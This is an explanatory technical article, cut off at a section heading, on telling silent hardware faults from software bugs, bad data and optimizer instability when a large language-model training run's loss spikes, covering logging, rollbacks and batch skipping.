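# Telling hardware faults from optimization instability when a large training run's loss spikes

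## What a loss spike is and the four things that can cause one

A loss spike is a sudden rise in training loss, the number that measures how badly a machine-learning model predicts its training data. In a healthy run, the loss falls quickly at first and then slowly for weeks or months, but occasionally it jumps. It usually comes back down within a few steps without intervention. Sometimes it stays up, and engineers have to restart the run from a saved copy. Large language models train on hundreds to tens of thousands of accelerators (GPUs or Google's TPUs) at once, so it is expensive to lose a day of training or spend a week looking for the cause in the wrong place.

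A loss spike can come from a chip that computes incorrectly, a mistake in the software or its arithmetic, a bad stretch of data, or the optimization algorithm itself. Telling these apart takes knowledge of both machine learning and high-performance computing (HPC), the general engineering of large parallel computations. Which of the two matters more determines which experts an organisation needs when a run goes wrong. It also affects whether withholding machine-learning knowledge from AI systems, as some have proposed, would stop them from keeping a large run going. If the diagnosis relies mostly on HPC, a system without machine-learning knowledge could still do so.

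### One training step

A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training repeats one step several hundred thousand times, changing every weight slightly each time. For example, the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model's training run, which began on 256 GPUs. At full size, each step processes 4,096 sequences, or 16 per GPU. Each sequence has 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a step covers about 33.6 million tokens.

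In the forward pass, which comes first, each GPU runs its 16 sequences through the model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token at every position. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 0.89 corresponds to a typical *p* of about 41%, and a loss of 5.4 to less than half a percent.

The backward pass then goes through the same computation in reverse to produce the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change as that weight changes. Each rank (one process of the job, usually tied to one accelerator) now has a gradient from its own share of the data. The ranks average these gradients over the network so that every copy of the model makes the same update, but this also spreads a problem on one machine to all the others.

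Next, the software limits the size of the averaged gradient. The gradient norm ‖*g*‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and if it exceeds a threshold τ, clipping scales the whole gradient down:

$$\tilde g_t = g_t \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert g_t \rVert}\right)$$

The gradient clipping rule comes from *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012), which was concerned with steep walls in the loss surface. A full-length step taken at such a wall moves the weights too far, while a short step in the same direction does not. With the threshold τ set to 1.0, a common setting, clipping divides a gradient of norm 50 by 50. In the largest run of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a 375-billion-parameter open model, clipping engaged on about 1.5% of steps in the first phase of training and 0.5% in the second. If the norm is infinite, the scaling factor τ/∞ is zero.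 Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that the whole batch then contributes nothing to the update, and the optimizer moves on old momentum alone.

The optimizer turns the clipped gradient into a change in the weights. Most large runs use some version of Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced. (Newer recipes, Mellum 2's among them, use an optimizer called Muon for the hidden layers and keep Adam for the first and last.) For each weight θ, Adam keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square:

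$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,\tilde g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,\tilde g_t^2$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}, \qquad \hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \quad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

Here η is the learning rate, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the hats mark the two averages after correction for having started at zero. The second average, *v*, is called the second moment. The common variant AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

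Because Adam divides by √*v*, the overall scale of the gradient cancels, and no weight moves by much more than η in one step. This only partly protects against a freak gradient. With the usual β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, if one entry of the gradient is suddenly far larger than everything before it, the weight moves by (0.1/√0.05)η, or about 0.45η. But both averages still contain the freak value at the next step, so the weight moves another 0.41η the same way, then 0.38η, then 0.35η, for a total of nearly 6η. Ordinary updates point in varying directions and mostly cancel, whereas these add up. Clipping beforehand doesn't help much either, since a gradient of norm 1 spread over 12 billion weights has typical entries of about 0.00001, and a single bad entry cut down to 1 is still far larger.

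The job saves a checkpoint at regular intervals (every 250 steps for *K2-Horizon*). Each checkpoint contains everything needed to restart the job, namely the weights, the optimizer's two averages and the position in the data.

### How the work divides, and in what numbers

Data parallelism trains several copies of the model and averages their gradients. Each data-parallel group is a set of machines that holds one full copy and trains it on its own share of each batch. Very large models do not fit on one accelerator, so engineers also split each copy across devices. Tensor parallelism splits individual weight matrices, so that each device computes a slice of every layer. *K2-Horizon* confines this to the 8 GPUs inside one machine because the slices have to exchange so much data. Pipeline parallelism gives each device a run of consecutive layers. These divisions matter when searching for one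 bad device among thousands.

The number format matters too. *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (Kalamkar, Mudigere and colleagues, 2019) compared the three most common formats. Each uses one bit for the sign and divides the rest between an exponent, which sets the range, and a mantissa, which sets the precision.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Gap between neighbours just above 1 |
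|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0000001 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | about 65,500 | 0.001 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.008 |

FP16 has such a narrow range that small gradients round to zero unless the software first multiplies the loss by a large factor. BF16 avoids this by trading precision for a wider range, and *ZipCCL* (2026) calls it the most commonly used format in language-model training. Runs seldom use BF16 for everything. *K2-Horizon*, for example, uses it for the forward and backward passes but keeps the master weights and sums the gradients in FP32.

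### Spike, divergence, NaN

How big a jump counts? *K2-Horizon* takes over a definition from its predecessor *K2-V2* (2025). Let *y* be the loss at a step, med the median loss over a trailing window of 1% of the run, and MAD the median distance of the losses in that window from the rolling median. Then

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - \mathrm{med}_t}{1.4826\;\mathrm{MAD}_t}$$

measures how many typical fluctuations the loss lies above its recent level. (The constant makes the denominator match a standard deviation when the noise is bell-shaped.) A spike starts when *z* exceeds 5 and ends once *z* has stayed below 2 for three steps. This is a sensitive test. One example from the 375B run is a single step at 1.07 against a baseline of 0.89, which gives a *z* of about 15, so one unit of *z* is about 0.012 and a rise of 0.06 would already have qualified. By this measure the run had 154 spikes on the path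 that led to the final model, and 222 more on stretches of training that a restart later discarded. In the first phase half of those on the final path lasted four steps or fewer.

Another spike in the same run was quite different. The loss climbed from about 0.9 to 5.4, stayed above 2 for 151 steps, and was still above its old level when that stretch of training ended, about 430 steps after the spike began. The run resumed from a checkpoint about 2,100 steps before the spike and passed the same point without incident. Divergence is a rise in loss from which the run does not recover without intervention. This was probably divergence, though training stopped too early to tell whether the loss would have recovered on its own.

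NaN ("not a number") is the value that floating-point arithmetic returns for an operation with no answer, such as zero divided by zero. Any sum that includes a NaN is itself NaN, so one NaN in one rank's gradient is still there after averaging across ranks, and it makes the gradient norm NaN. Clipping then scales the whole gradient by a factor computed from that norm, which makes every entry NaN. The next update turns every weight into NaN unless the software checks for this and skips the step.

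### The four causes

A chip that fails outright is easy to detect because the job crashes or the machine reports a fault. Silent data corruption (SDC), in which hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error, is harder to detect. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters in *SDCs in the Wild*. In one case, a GPU miscalculated the remainder of a division while preparing token numbers, and the program crashed a few lines later in code that was correct.

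A wrong number in a gradient may not crash the run. In BF16, flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 turns it into 1.7 × 10³⁸, while flipping the last mantissa bit changes it by less than 1%. Altenbernd and colleagues deliberately flipped bits in the matrix multiplications of small models, far more often than real hardware would, and only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect. Some of those flips, in the backward pass, raised the gradient norm from its usual value of about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹.

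Software can also cause a loss spike on flawless chips. In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) studied a failure that users had been reporting for over two years. A small GPT-2 model, training in BF16 with a memory-saving routine called flash attention, runs normally for several thousand steps and then its loss explodes. Rounding errors normally cancel, but in this routine they were biased in one direction and accumulated in the weights. Replacing one formula in the backward pass with an algebraically identical one fixed the problem.

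Bad data is the most intuitive of the four causes. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* traces two loss spikes at the very start of training to sequences with little variety, such as a single token repeated across the entire context. The fix was to drop any sample with fewer than 82 distinct tokens out of 8,192. Elsewhere, the report attributes periodic *drops* in the loss to such samples, which also makes sense because a repeated token is easy to predict. Whether the loss rises or falls, the batch differs from its neighbours and produces a different gradient.

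The fourth cause is optimization instability, which can produce a spike even when nothing is broken. In a valley whose walls have curvature *c*, a plain gradient step of size η multiplies the weights' distance from the floor by 1 − η*c*. The distance shrinks if *c* is below 2/η and grows if *c* is above it. With η = 0.95 and *c* = 3, the factor is −1.85, so each step lands higher on the opposite wall and the loss grows 3.4-fold. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) shows a complete spike, including the recovery, in a two-weight model where the valley is steeper in some places than in others. Starting on a steep part with η = 0.95, the loss rises tenfold within two steps. The weights then happen to land where the curvature is 2.01, just under the limit of 2/η ≈ 2.11, and settle.

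Whether spikes in large runs work this way is an open question. Those runs use Adam rather than plain gradient steps, and Adam has its own failure modes, such as a stale second-moment estimate. In *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023) studied runs of up to 546 billion parameters at Meta and argued that Adam's update can become large while pointing in a direction almost unrelated to downhill. Model design can also cause instability. A 32-billion-parameter run by the open-model project Marin became unstable between roughly 70,000 and 80,000 steps, and was finally stabilized by an architecture change that rescales some of the quantities inside attention.

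### Why they look the same, and how they combine

All four causes damage the run by putting an abnormal gradient into the average or an abnormal update into the weights, whether the source is a defective multiplier, a biased rounding error, a page of one repeated token or a step that is too long. The usual log records only a few summary numbers from after that point, so different causes can look alike in it. Suppose 255 of 256 ranks return much the same gradient and the last returns that gradient a thousand times too large. The average is then (255 + 1,000)/256, or about five times its normal size, and a batch of strange text could easily produce the same increase.

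A strange batch or a hardware error in the forward pass can raise the loss on the same step, before any weights change. These two causes look alike. Altenbernd and colleagues acknowledge that the brief blips from their forward-pass faults can't be distinguished from ordinary training behaviour. Zheng and colleagues write that spikes from silent data corruption (SDC) "appear identical to software bugs or numerical instabilities".

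The causes also combine. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on another open model family, found that spikes often coincided with long repeated phrases in the data, but the same phrase could trigger a spike in one ordering of the data and not after a reshuffle. Whether a spike occurred therefore depended on both the data and the model's state when it reached that data.

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case. A model's last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 150 to all of them changes nothing. The raw gradient's entries sum to zero across the vocabulary, so they don't change the average logit. Adam divides each entry by its own √*v*, which differs between common and rare tokens, so the sum is no longer zero and the average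 drifts. The drift is harmless in exact arithmetic, but BF16 is less precise for larger numbers. Neighbouring values are 1/64 apart between 2 and 4, and 1 apart between 128 and 256. Logits of 2.0 and 2.4 make one token about 1.5 times as likely as the other, but if both increase by 150, they round to the same number.

Chen and colleagues trained 28-million-parameter models far past the usual length, at deliberately high learning rates, and varied only the precision of that last layer. The loss diverged earliest when everything in the layer was stored in BF16 and later with the usual mix of BF16 and FP32. In full FP32, it stayed stable for all five random seeds. The learning rates were higher than a production run would use, and the team says it doesn't know how far the result carries over to large models. Keeping the BF16 arithmetic but replacing Adam with a simpler optimizer on that layer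 also prevented the failure, so an engineer could have found a working fix by blaming either Adam or BF16.

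## What the training logs can and cannot show

After a spike, an engineer usually starts with the loss and gradient norm curves, which each have one value per step and describe the job as a whole. The ranks average their gradients before the software records the gradient norm, and this removes most of the evidence about where an error started. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) explains that a wrong contribution no longer identifies its source once it has been averaged and sent back to every rank.

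### One wrong number on its way to the weights

Take a run with 256 ranks, a clean gradient norm of 0.5 and a clipping limit of 1. One chip gets a single entry of its gradient wrong and returns 2.56 × 10⁸. Averaging divides that by 256, so every rank ends up with the same gradient, in which one entry is 10⁶. The norm becomes

$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + (10^6)^2} \approx 10^6$$

and clipping multiplies everything by a millionth. The bad entry shrinks to 1. All the other entries together, which had a norm of 0.5, now have a norm of 0.0000005.

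So the model learns almost nothing from this batch, but its weights don't blow up. For a healthy weight, Adam's average gradient falls to 0.9 of its old value and the square root of its second moment falls to √0.95 of its old value, so the weight moves about 92% as far as it did on the previous step, in the same direction. The weight with the bad entry moves by nearly six times the learning rate over the following steps, as in the earlier Adam example, but it is one weight among billions. On the charts, the gradient norm jumps by a factor of two million while the loss hardly changes.

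A much smaller error can do the same harm to that weight without leaving a noticeable trace in the logs. In a 12-billion-weight model with a gradient norm of 0.5, a typical gradient entry is about 0.000005. If a fault changes one entry to 0.1, some 20,000 times the typical size, the norm rises only from 0.50 to 0.51, which doesn't trigger clipping and wouldn't attract attention. But Adam scales each entry by that entry's own history, so the affected weight still moves by nearly six learning rates.

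If the software sums the squared gradient entries in FP32, an entry above about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ makes the gradient norm infinite, because its square exceeds the format's largest value. Clipping then multiplies the gradient by zero, which discards the batch. If the entry itself is infinite, multiplying it by zero gives NaN, which spreads to every weight unless the software skips the step.

In all these examples, the error is in the gradient of a single weight. The backward pass also computes the gradient with respect to each layer's inputs and passes it to the layer below. An error in that gradient enters the weight gradients of every layer further down. Many entries can then be wrong at once, and clipping leaves a full-length step in a bad direction.

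An error in the forward pass affects the loss on the same step, but an error on one rank has little effect on the average loss. If one rank's output turned to noise, its loss would be about the same as from guessing evenly among 100,000 tokens, which is ln 100,000, or 11.5. If the other 255 ranks stayed at 0.9, the average would rise by 10.6/256, or 0.04. That is less than the threshold for a spike in the *K2-Horizon* detector, which was a rise of about 0.06.

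In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates, fixed one signal at a time at 0 or 1, and ran 63 small test programs. Of the roughly 600 million wrong values the faults produced, only 1.01% were NaN or infinite. About half were zeros, partly because the programs' output memory started out as zeros and some faults stopped anything from overwriting it. Most of the rest were ordinary-looking numbers, usually with several flipped bits, and the exponent bits flipped least often. Altenbernd and colleagues found that only exponent flips did measurable harm in their models, so most corruption would be too mild to trigger the usual alarms. However, the 1% is a share of wrong values, not of faulty chips, and a chip that corrupts thousands of values may produce a NaN quite soon.

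### Faulty machines and injected faults

The closest evidence to a real incident comes from Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. They used 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent data corruption and paired each with a healthy machine. They trained the same model on both, using a compiler that makes healthy machines produce bit-identical results, so any difference between the two came from the fault.

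The errors varied widely between machines. One machine corrupted nearly 3% of the values coming out of attention, while some produced no errors in the same test. Errors often came in bursts, with long error-free stretches between them. A few values were wrong by a factor of more than a trillion. But during training of a 32-layer model built like Llama 3 8B, the error in the whole gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's norm on any machine at any step. An error of 5.1% changes the norm by only about 0.13% if it points in a direction unrelated to the true gradient.

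Pre-training loss on all 15 faulty machines was nearly identical to the healthy machine's. But the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy copy, at similar speeds on most machines despite their very different error rates. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors mainly nudge training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface then drives the weights further apart. The different path isn't necessarily worse. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on question-answering tasks, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. On one task, though, several machines had large loss spikes, and one spike came so late in the run that the final model scored zero.

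The team saw no spikes in pre-training, perhaps because the runs were too short or the model too small. They also trained on single machines, without the averaging across many machines that dilutes errors in a production run. Measuring the errors also affected how often they occurred. One machine made errors at every step when the team compared gradients once per step, but very rarely when they compared the output of every layer, probably because the extra checks left the chip less busy. Heavy logging meant to catch a faulty chip may therefore stop it from making errors.

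Three members of the team later studied what makes a quiet fault visible, using 12 faulty machines and a 24-layer model. At a moderate learning rate, the worst final loss was 0.17% above the healthy machine's. At ten times that rate, five machines did clearly worse, and training on one of them diverged after a spike around step 2,000. Raising Adam's β₂ from 0.95 to 0.999 had a similar effect, with six machines clearly worse. Those settings also gave the healthy machine more spikes. When the faulty machines started from a healthy checkpoint taken at step 2,000, the same high learning rate raised their loss by at most 0.05%, so the vulnerable period was early training.

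Sometimes a faulty chip causes loss spikes only when the optimizer is already close to instability. Lowering the learning rate may then stop the spikes while the chip keeps producing wrong results, so their disappearance does not rule out a hardware fault.

Model size mattered too. On one machine, the default model ran without errors, but a model with much wider layers had huge gradient spikes, then a slow rise in the loss, then NaN. Skipping the NaN steps didn't prevent the run from diverging after about 1,500 steps.

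Researchers can't control when or where a faulty machine fails, so other groups inject the errors themselves. Altenbernd and colleagues did this in experiments they call stress tests. In one set, they varied how often a fault struck a 60-million-parameter model on one GPU. After 1,000 steps, the loss was 4.30 without faults, 7.38 with a fault at every step, 4.77 with a fault at one step in ten, and 4.33 with a fault at one step in a hundred. Faults at one step in a thousand made no difference. In runs of 10,000 steps, with a burst of faults about every hundred steps, the final loss rose from 3.50 to 3.61 at 60 million parameters and from 3.26 to 3.34 at 1.3 billion. The healthy runs had reached those higher losses 3,000 to 4,000 steps before the end, so each burst set training back by an average of 30 to 40 steps.

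In the same experiments, the size of the weight update jumped immediately after a fault in the backward pass. The loss then climbed gradually over the following steps and settled slightly above its old level. With clipping switched off, a single corrupted gradient made Adam's second moment infinite. Dividing by infinity gives zero, so the affected weights stopped moving and training stalled.

Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, studied permanent defects, which can strike again and again for the rest of the run. They simulated faults in the design of Nvidia's H100 GPU, recorded the resulting error patterns, and replayed those patterns in 7,664 complete training runs of GPT-2 models with 124 and 355 million parameters. They describe four kinds of damage:

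- The loss spikes and recovers, because NaNs are rare and the software skips those steps.
- The loss spikes and then keeps getting worse, because NaNs come so often that the software skips too many steps.
- The loss settles above its normal level without any NaN.
- The loss looks normal while the weights drift away from those of a healthy run.

The last two would never trigger a spike alarm. Between 57% and 76% of runs, depending on the number format, ended with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) within 1% of normal. Faults on 1% of steps or fewer had no detectable effect on perplexity, and harm began to show at 5%. But models from the spike-and-recover and drift groups did slightly worse than healthy ones on tests of reading and reasoning, so perplexity did not reflect all of the damage.

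The number format affects what an engineer would see. For the smaller model, 27% of the BF16 runs crashed and 6% finished with a changed perplexity, compared with 17% and 11% of the FP16 runs. In FP8, an 8-bit format, 42% crashed and almost none degraded without crashing.

The location of the fault mattered more than whether the software checked for NaN. Errors in the weight gradients did little harm, which Tyagi and colleagues attribute to Adam's momentum and to averaging over the 16 GPUs. Errors in the forward pass or in the gradients passed between layers caused the most crashes. Averaging dilutes these errors too, but only after they have spread to other layers.

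*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most awkward result for anyone watching a loss curve. In attention, each token has a query, a key and a value. An attention logit is the product of one token's query with another's key. The softmax function turns these logits into weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time in one part of one layer, on 1% of steps, in two models of about 130 million parameters. They compared the largest rise in the loss with the rise that remained at the end.

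Corrupted attention values and corrupted feed-forward outputs made the loss jump, but the effect faded. Corrupted queries and keys barely moved the loss at first, yet left the largest deviation at the end. They are hard to see because the softmax makes the attention weights sum to 1 however wrong a query is. The output is therefore an average of legitimate values and has an ordinary size, even though it is taken over the wrong tokens. The lasting harm is harder to explain. Xia and colleagues attribute it to the misdirected attention shaping later updates, but they followed the models for fewer than 1,000 steps.

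In a further test on a 1-billion-parameter model with only ten corrupted numbers per fault, the final loss was 0.017 too high. Neither an alarm for loss spikes nor a check for NaN and infinity reduced this error.

### The signatures side by side

The table compares these patterns with those of the other three causes. Its last column shows how useful each clue is for telling the causes apart.

| Clue | Faulty chip | Software or arithmetic | Bad data | Optimizer | Value of the clue |
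|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | Any step, with more harm early in training | After a change of code or settings, or after rounding errors build up | The step when the batch arrives | Mostly while the learning rate is high | Shifts the odds |
| Width | One step for a rare error, repeated spikes for a frequent one | Often persists once it starts | One step, or longer if the batch upsets the weights | One step to hundreds | Shifts the odds slightly |
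| Recovery | Usual if errors are rare | Unusual without a fix | Usual | Either | Shifts the odds slightly |
| Gradient norm | Unchanged, or a jump of any size up to infinity | Jump, infinity or NaN | Jump | Jump, sometimes after a short rise | Shifts the odds, mainly when the value is absurdly large |
| Spread across ranks | One rank, or one machine | Usually all ranks | The rank that got the batch | All ranks | Separates chip and data from the other two |
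| Recurrence | Same machine, on varying steps and data | Same code and settings, on any machine | Same batch, with the model in a similar state | Same stretch of training, on any machine | Separates best, but takes reruns |

The timing of spikes partly follows the learning rate. In the *K2-Horizon* family, the smallest model trained with a falling learning rate, and 91% of its spikes came in the first 40% of the run. In the runs that held the rate constant, that share was between 43% and 67%. This suggests that the optimizer caused many of the spikes, but faulty chips also did the most visible harm early in training and at high learning rates.

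A spike's duration is a better guide to what will happen next than to its cause. *HLAT* (2024), which describes a language model trained on Amazon's Trainium chips, reports that jumps in the gradient norm often lasted a single step and did no permanent damage, whereas sustained jumps lead to divergence even with gradient clipping.

The gradient norm is a poor way to tell hardware faults from optimization instability, because it can jump even without a hardware fault. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdaGC*, deliberately produced loss spikes by raising Adam's β₂, by lowering its ε, and by running one normalization step in BF16 instead of FP32. Across their experiments, the spikes coincided with abrupt changes in the gradient norm. *SPAM* (2025) found the same coincidence in ordinary training of models from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, though less often on cleaner data. In *K2-V2*,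 spikes in the norm and in the loss both cluster in the first half of training.

The gradient norm also gives little warning of a spike. For the 375B model, *K2-Horizon* estimated the odds that a spike starts at a given step from the norm over the preceding steps. A norm one standard deviation above usual in the last ten steps nearly doubled the odds, but that rise may be the beginning of the spike itself. The norm 11 to 100 steps earlier made no measurable difference. An absurd value is more informative. If the norm jumps to 10¹⁵ for one step without affecting the loss, a wrong number from a chip or an overflow in the code is a more likely cause than unusual text.

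Recurrence is the strongest clue, though it can mislead. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes lasting jumps in the loss of a chemistry model called MIST. The jumps appeared on supercomputers with three generations of Nvidia GPUs and under several shufflings of the data, so no single bad chip or batch could have caused them all.

*K2-Horizon* reports a less clear-cut case, in which the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18 near step 199,555. Six restarts from checkpoints shortly before the spike reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked within the next few steps. Random hardware errors wouldn't recur so consistently at nearly the same step, so the data or the state of the model is the likelier cause. Yet a restart from step 196,000 passed the same point without a spike. If the batches came in the same order, the data alone wasn't enough to cause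 the spike.

A spike that disappears after a restart doesn't prove there was a hardware fault. Wang, Li and colleagues restarted a run with the same data and random seed, and the spike did not recur, because flash attention's backward pass adds numbers in a varying order and rounds them slightly differently each time.

### Logs worth adding

The row on spread across ranks is the only one that separates causes without a rerun, but the usual logs don't contain the data for it. Each rank has to record its own loss and gradient norm before averaging. In the earlier example, one rank's oversized gradient raised the average only fivefold, but per-rank logs would contain one value at 1,000 and 255 values near 1. The chip is the most likely cause if the outlier is on the same rank again a day later with different text, while the data is the most likely cause if the outlier moves to whichever rank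 holds a certain batch.

Logging gradient norms per rank has practical limits. In *K2-Horizon*'s setup, the software combines each layer's gradients and divides them across the GPUs, so no GPU keeps a full gradient and the code has to compute the per-rank norm before that step. Tensor parallelism mixes results between the GPUs of one machine inside every layer, so the log may narrow a fault to one machine but not to one GPU. Healthy ranks also have different norms because each trains on different text, so SCOUT compares ranks only after giving them the same input. Without identical input, per-rank logs reveal large errors but miss the few-percent errors that Ma and colleagues measured.

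Xia and colleagues built a more sensitive comparison. Each layer adds its output to a running set of numbers for every token. The team logged how much that addition changed the typical size of those numbers on each rank, and compared each rank with the median of the others. On one model, this caught 41 of 48 large faults (100,000 corrupted numbers) and 17 of 48 small ones (ten corrupted numbers). On another, it caught 32 large faults and 7 small ones. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. The method also identifies a suspect rank, but it misses faults in queries and keys, so the team does that calculation twice.

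Logging the largest attention logit is a promising way to detect those faults, because the software can record it before the softmax hides the damage. When Altenbernd and colleagues corrupted the logit calculation, the largest logit rose to between 3,000 and 3 × 10²⁰. They argue that normal training can't raise it that much in one step, since even an unusually large weight update changes the logits far less, and they call a sudden jump a strong indicator of corruption. A slow climb over hundreds of steps suggests instead that the model itself is becoming unstable.

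The average and overall size of the output logits are worth logging for a similar reason. In the failure that Chen and colleagues studied, the average logit would have shown an upward drift while the loss still looked healthy. Such a steady drift suggests an interaction between the optimizer and the number format rather than a faulty chip.

The last addition to the logs is the size of the weight update. Altenbernd and colleagues take the root mean square of the update in each group of weights and log the largest. This value jumps before the loss does, and logging it with their detector running slows training by about 1%. It is a better alarm than the gradient norm because it measures how much Adam changes the weights. It does little to identify the cause, since a hardware fault, a bad batch or an unstable optimizer can each produce an oversized update.

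## Rolling back, skipping data and testing the data explanation

Engineers usually have to respond to a spike before they know its cause, because the job keeps updating the weights while they read the logs. They can let the run continue, skip the suspicious update, roll back to a checkpoint and either repeat the same steps or skip the data around the spike, or stop the job.

### Whether to intervene

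Continuing the run wastes no work if the loss recovers, as it usually does. *BioMatrix* (2026) describes further training of language models on a mixture of text, biological sequences and molecular structures. The loss spiked several times at both model sizes, and each time it returned to its earlier path within a few steps. Checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike had about the same loss on held-out data. This suggests that short spikes needn't do lasting damage, though small declines in ability may not show up in held-out loss, as Tyagi and colleagues showed by simulating hardware faults. If a faulty chip caused the spike, the chip is still in the job after the loss recovers.

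Longer spikes are more dangerous. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the report on a 300-billion-parameter model called Ling, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, after which benchmark scores sometimes fell close to random guessing. The *K2-V2* team also saw wide spikes hurt performance on later tasks, so its software rolls back automatically only for those. The rule looks at the losses *y* in the last *w* steps and requires two things:

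$$\min(y_{t-w+1},\dots,y_t) > T_{\min} \quad\text{and}\quad \max(y_{t-w+1},\dots,y_t) > T_{\max}$$

The first condition ignores a spike that has already recovered. The second ignores a loss that is only slightly too high.

*K2-Horizon* uses a window of 10 steps with thresholds of 0.97 and 1.2, for a run whose normal loss was about 0.88 late in the first phase. The run's single-step spike to 1.07 wouldn't trigger a rollback, but its long climb to 5.4 would. A looser test, with a window of 5 steps and thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, only notifies the engineers. The thresholds need adjusting whenever the normal loss changes. In the second phase, which used different data, the loss was still about 1.01 after 50,000 steps, so most healthy steps would have met the first condition.

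When a rollback is triggered, the software returns to the last checkpoint before the spike. With a checkpoint every 250 steps and a spike at step 199,555, that is step 199,500. Going back so few steps means repeating little training, but it fails if the weights were already in a bad state when the job saved that checkpoint. This probably explains why *K2-Horizon* got past that spike only after a restart from step 196,000. New spikes then appeared near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The job restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got it past the last of these. The team deliberately lets the software keep restarting from the same checkpoint, because repeated failures at one step alert an engineer to choose an earlier one.

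During pre-training, the 375B run rolled back to a checkpoint older than the latest one 40 times, and 35 of those rollbacks followed a spike. The longest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens.

Halting leaves the whole cluster idle, so it makes sense mainly when more training could do harm, such as when one machine repeatedly stands out in the per-rank logs. If that machine is faulty, every new checkpoint may contain its errors, and the longer the run continues, the more training will have to be rolled back.

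Whichever option they choose, engineers should first save the evidence that a restart could destroy. This includes the checkpoints on both sides of the spike, the batch numbers, and a list of which machine held which rank. The *K2-V2* software backs up the relevant checkpoints automatically. *K2-Horizon* gradually deletes older checkpoints and usually keeps only one every 5,000 steps, so an engineer who waits too long may have no checkpoint close to the spike to test.

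### Skipping an update

Software can also avoid a rollback by discarding a suspicious gradient before it changes the weights. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a 1.6-billion-parameter model whose training outsiders can audit. Its training software skips five optimizer steps whenever the gradient norm before clipping exceeds 5, about 39 times the median. Only two batches in 80,957 steps triggered the rule, with norms of 5.78 and 6.88. The run therefore skipped only ten updates, but a rule like this protects only against extreme gradients.

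When the Ling team detects a loss spike, it skips the update and puts the batch back at a random point later in training, so the model still learns from the data. If the team records the loss when the batch comes back, the second attempt also tests whether the batch is harmful, without a separate experiment.

Another approach is to reject batches whose loss is too high. *Reactive Optimizers* (2026) tested an optimizer that an AI agent revises during training. It inserted four stretches of random images and labels into the training data of a small image classifier without telling the agent. The first two stretches lowered test accuracy by 50 and 66 points, about as much as with ordinary optimizers. The agent tried reducing the influence of high-loss data, then clipping, and finally wrote a gate that holds back batches whose loss is far above that of recent clean ones.

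Random labels are worthless, but real text with a high loss may be difficult and useful. When Chen and colleagues excluded the highest-loss tokens, even as little as 0.2% of all tokens, the visible spikes disappeared but the model learned less well. Skipping whole batches and restoring the earlier optimizer state only postponed the next spike.

### The PaLM case

Data skipping is best known from PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model that Google trained on TPUs and described in 2022. *COPUS* (Sakip, Fuadi and colleagues, 2026) reports about 20 loss spikes in PaLM's training. According to Molybog and colleagues, Google's engineers restarted from a checkpoint roughly 100 steps before each spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches, including those just before and during the spike. The spikes did not return.

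Suppose a spike starts at step 50,000. The engineers restart from step 49,900 and skip 300 batches, so the next batch the model trains on is number 50,201. It never trains on the data around the spike, and it trains on each later batch after 300 fewer updates than in the original run. Even skipping 500 batches for each of 20 spikes would discard only 10,000 batches.

The team also fed the skipped batches to the model at another point in training, and no spike occurred, so the batches alone were not enough to cause one. The state of the model shortly before the spike wasn't enough either, because training continued normally from there on other data. Molybog and colleagues infer that the spikes came from an interaction between the batch and the state of the run. Adam's second moments are one possible cause of such an interaction, because the same large gradient moves a weight much further after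 a series of tiny gradients than after a series of large ones.

Molybog and colleagues saw similar instability in Meta's 546-billion-parameter model, which was trained on GPUs instead of TPUs and with different code and data. Meta's engineers also skipped batches, but the loss recovered from most spikes within about a dozen steps without skipping. A 65-billion-parameter model was less unstable, and models with 30 and 7 billion parameters did not diverge explosively. These results make it unlikely that one faulty machine or one bad dataset explains the general pattern, though either could still have caused an individual spike.

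### Why a skip can work for the wrong reason

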